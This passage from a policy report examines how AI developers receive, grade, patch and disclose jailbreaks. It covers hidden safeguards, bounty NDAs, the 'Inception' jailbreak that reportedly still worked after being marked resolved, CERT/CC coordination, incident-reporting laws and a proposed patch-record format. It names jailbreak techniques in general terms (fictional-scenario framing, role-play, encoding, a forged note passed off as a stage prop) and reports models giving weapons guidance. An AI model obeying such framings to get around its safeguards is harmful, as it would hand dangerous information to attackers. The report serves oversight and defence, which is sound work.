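The case for hiding a safeguard is mainly practical. A company can release a hidden one quickly and aim it narrowly, because people who don't know it has fired can't reword their requests to avoid it. Anthropic warned that a visible version might be easier to get around and might flag more harmless requests while the company refined its classifiers.

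Anthropic estimated that the original safeguard would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But it could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If they each sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would be weakening roughly 30% of the answers they received (0.03 ÷ 0.1), or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

The strongest objections came from people who use the model for research. If someone compares Fable 5 with other models on a task that triggers the safeguard, the published result will be wrong, and neither the researcher nor the readers will know. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy could silently damage all sorts of work, including his own. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, feared it would impair AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's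 disease. Anthropic said its classifiers targeted only frontier language model development, so he may have been too pessimistic, but he couldn't check because the safeguard was hidden.

Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to correct. A user whose harmless request triggers it sees only a poor answer, blames the model and has nothing to appeal. Nobody reports the false positive, so the company loses information too. Users could complain about Fable 5's biology filter only because they saw the fallback.

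Another objection was commercial. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. Anthropic's stated worry about safety may be sincere, but the safeguard also slowed its competitors, and outsiders could not tell which requests it affected. A company that clearly benefits from a restriction has more reason than usual to disclose when it applies.

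Secrecy might not have worked well against Anthropic's main targets, rival laboratories. The system card had announced the policy, so a rival would have known to check the code it received. A laboratory can run the code, measure its speed and compare it with that of another model's code. A student or a small research group is less likely to have time for these tests.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Most patches start with a report, so a company's record of its patches is limited by its system for receiving reports. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argued in AI Frontiers that such systems work badly. Both have an interest in the matter, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself and FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments.

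They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Each company runs a programme that pays for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the jailbreak to staff, who grade it by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

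Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the company blocks it. But these agreements have no end date. They may prevent a researcher from telling one company about a jailbreak found in another's programme, even if it works on both companies' models. They also help keep repair times secret, since the person who reported a jailbreak often knows best how long it kept working.

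Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 has much looser terms. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of government pressure after the suspension, not because cyber risks are different. That is plausible, but cyber and biological risks do differ in practice. Security researchers have decades of experience publishing flaws safely, while instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after a company fixes the jailbreak that produced them.

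Google DeepMind, Meta and the former xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that such programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label an answer as unsafe but could not describe the technique behind it, and they received no acknowledgement.

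Reports are worth accepting even though, as Google points out, a company can't permanently fix the underlying weakness by answering one. In the Rapid Response experiments, engineers needed only a few examples to block most attacks of the same kind. Google's own research on Gemini used thousands of successful attacks as training data, and a reporting channel could supply more.

Providing an email address for safety reports is not enough either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that Grok had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. The security company Mindgard had the same experience with OpenAI before the BBC asked about ChatGPT's image safeguards.

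Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Legal scholars quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2024 that a company's record of its model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. That risk could give a company a reason to leave reports unacknowledged or keep poor records of its patches. But good records could also help it show that it acted promptly. Researchers have legal worries too, because looking for harmful answers can break a company's usage rules, and protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks.

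### Disagreements over severity

Companies usually decide for themselves whether something counts as a jailbreak and how serious it is. Soon after Fable 5's release, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. The screenshots could be genuine and still not show one, if the filters were not meant to stop those answers. Readers could not tell whether this was the case because they had no agreed standard.

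Anthropic's draft severity scale could be used here, but only if someone outside the company could check the score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, and let researchers appeal to an independent assessor. Company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the assessor, and the company would publish how often it did so.

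The severity of a finding affects how quickly a company patches its model. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for updates and do not guarantee that they will act.

### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

In December 2026, a security researcher complained that Anthropic had declared a jailbreak fixed when it still worked, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). By his account, he had found seven ways to get dangerous information from large language models, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market launch, he retried one of them, which he calls Inception, and the same prompts worked. He also says Anthropic did not answer his messages.

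AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) identifies the researcher as Kuszmar, who described the jailbreaks in an IEEE Spectrum essay in July 2026. But Anthropic could have learned of the technique much earlier. On April 25, 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles reports of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note about a jailbreak with the same name and listed Claude among the affected services. The note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes the jailbreak in general terms as a request to imagine a fictional scenario. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) dates Anthropic's stock market launch to November 19, 2026, so Kuszmar's retest came almost 19 months after the note.

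The complaint is one person's account, and a successful retest does not show how often the jailbreak works. Some of the information he obtained, such as a recipe for a petrol bomb, is fairly easy to find elsewhere. Still, the prompts a company has already received are the easiest to test. If his account is accurate, Anthropic may never have blocked the technique, or it may have blocked it on an older model and failed to check the successors. "Resolved" could also have meant only that staff had closed the report. A regression test with the original prompts would have revealed the problem in any of these cases, provided someone ran them enough times.

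The dispute also shows that a company can improve its published average repair time simply by closing reports sooner. A repair should therefore count as complete only when the patch has reached every affected surface and passed a retest, preferably by the person who reported the jailbreak.

### Sharing reports between companies

Ordinary software has had a neutral body for such reports, CERT/CC, since 1988. It receives a report, tells all the affected companies and agrees on an embargo, a period when nobody publishes the details while the companies work on a fix. It then publishes an advisory. This prevents any company from suppressing the finding indefinitely and means the person reporting it doesn't have to contact each company separately.

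CERT/CC already handles some jailbreaks this way, as its note on Inception shows. The note has a number, VU#667211, so researchers and journalists can refer to the same problem even if NVIDIA succeeds in keeping AI models out of the CVE list. But the note only describes the vulnerability, so it can't replace each company's record of what it changed.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a first step towards an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. With the tool, researchers don't need to find the right contact at each company. It can't make a company reply, and the project is at an early stage.

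The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, privately share information about vulnerabilities and how to fix them. This could be faster than a public process, because engineers can exchange examples of a new attack and retrain their filters on them. But the public does not know how much members use the agreement, or whether a patch at one company leads to patches at the others.

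The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would check researchers' identities, grade the severity of each report with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the companies, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. Its large collection of working jailbreaks, many of them for dangerous subjects, would make it an attractive target for thieves, so it would need to store the prompts securely and delete those it no longer needed.

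### What the law requires

Current laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to report harm and rarely require them to report patches. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report both to the authorities. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

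If a researcher reports a jailbreak and the company fixes it before anyone uses it to do harm, these deadlines will usually not apply. A more relevant part of the code requires a company that signs it to update its safety report on a model when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for weapons instructions might require an update, but a minor one probably would not. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the company publishes at most a summary.

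California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers catastrophic harm and certain cases in which someone steals a model's weights, developers lose control of a model, or a model deceives them, but it does not cover every broken safeguard. The law also requires a public report when a company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A company that retrains a separate filter could reasonably argue that it has not modified the model.

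New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely but shortens the usual deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours.

On the public evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak in June was not reportable under any of these rules, because nobody has shown that it led to serious harm. Anthropic's later promise to notify federal agencies of significant jailbreaks goes further than these laws. SB 53 does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that announced a fix it knew was useless might break that rule if the jailbreak was dangerous enough.

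### A record for each patch

Companies could keep a short standard record of each patch without waiting for a new law. One record per patch is more practical than one per jailbreak, because a single change to a filter might stop many jailbreaks. Research by one of the two *AI Frontiers* authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in each of two frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

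The table lists eight proposed fields, filled in for the classifier that Anthropic retrained in June 2026. For the severity field, Willison quotes Anthropic's early description of the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

| Field | What to record | Fable 5 classifier fix | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What happened, who reported it and when | Amazon's researchers got around the cybersecurity filter; Amazon called officials on June 11 | The researchers' full report |
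| Severity | A score, its date and who assigned it | Potentially narrow at first, later "minor", both according to Anthropic | A score on Anthropic's own scale |
| Layer changed | System prompt, filter, activations, weights or account controls | Cybersecurity classifier | The new rules and examples |
| Versions and surfaces | Every model version and product, with dates | Fable 5, from July 1, in Anthropic's own products first | A version number for the classifier |
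| Tests | Success rates before and after, on known attacks, variants and harmless requests | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked; CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Number of attempts, results for variants, CAISI's scores |
| Known costs | Harmless uses that may fail, with rates | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging | How many more |
| Approver | The person or role that approved release | The Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30 | Who approved the classifier at Anthropic |
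| Expiry or review date | When the company will remove, replace or retest the patch | No date; Anthropic promised to reduce false alarms in the following weeks | Whether later versions of Fable kept the classifier |

Anthropic published something for almost every field of the record, which is more than most companies have done for a single patch. The largest gaps concern tests and disruption to legitimate work. A customer who writes security software could learn from the record that the patch might interrupt their work, but not whether this would happen once a month or once an hour.

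Several of these fields would have helped xAI if it had kept such records for Grok. In July 2025, it would have had to enter the code that assembles the prompt as a separate layer, and might have reviewed changes to that code more carefully. In January 2026, it would have had to list the private chatbot as a surface that the clothing restriction did not cover. The approver field makes it easier to spot an unauthorised edit like the one in May 2025, because nobody with the authority to approve it would have signed the record.

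The review date is easy to forget because a temporary patch causes few problems for the people who wrote it. When Anthropic's published system prompt stopped mentioning the safeguard for AI development in November 2026, users could not tell whether the company had ended it. A review date would have given the company an occasion to tell them. The date might be two weeks away for a crude emergency block, or the release of the next model for a mature filter, since engineers have to repeat the tests then anyway.

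A record that the company's software creates during release is more reliable than one the company writes afterward. The software can fill in the date, versions and test results automatically, and block the patch if a field is empty. In an emergency, staff could release the patch after recording only the trigger, layer, surfaces and approver, and add the rest within a few days. Old entries should stay visible when someone corrects them. Anthropic's revised system card shows why, since its changelog records that the safeguard changed but readers need Willison's blog for the original wording.

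### How much to publish, and when

Publishing patch records can help attackers, because a record that describes exactly what a filter now blocks shows them where to look for gaps. Software companies face the same problem, but their fixes usually close a hole completely for everyone who installs them, so publishing afterwards is fairly safe. A patched jailbreak, however, often still works in some altered form, and the same technique may also work on another company's model or on downloaded models that nobody can update.

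Keeping patch details secret also has limits. CNAS (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Experts like these don't need a company's patch notes to find jailbreaks. People with less skill benefit more from published details, but they mainly need a working prompt, which a useful record can leave out.

Companies can therefore publish different fields at different times. Suppose a company patches the jailbreak that presents a forged doctor's note as a stage prop. On the day of the patch, it could announce that it has changed a filter for forged documents in its app and API, and that some requests from theatre companies may fail. Users need this information immediately, and it gives attackers little help. After an embargo of perhaps 90 days, or sooner if every affected company has finished its repairs,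 it could add the general technique, the severity, the test results and the repair time. It would never publish the exact prompt, the forged notes or the filter's threshold, but a regulator or an independent tester could examine them in confidence.

The embargo needs a fixed end, or companies will be tempted to extend it whenever the results are embarrassing. An outside body such as CERT/CC could approve an extension if publication would still be dangerous. For biological weapons, it might permanently allow the company to describe the technique only as "role-play" or "encoding". Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar division for NDAs. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

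Notices to individual users involve the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. A notice that a filter has fired lets an honest user rephrase the question, appeal or use another model, but an attacker also learns from it that the last attempt failed. The company can reduce the attacker's advantage by naming only the general subject, as Fable 5's API does, and by limiting how often one account can trigger the filter.

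A company might still have a good reason to hide a safeguard briefly, for example while it investigates an account that seems to be preparing an attack. It could then complete the patch record at once, give it to an outside body in confidence, and set a date by which it must either tell users about the safeguard or remove it. Anthropic's original plan for AI development requests had no such date and would have applied to people the company did not suspect of anything dangerous.
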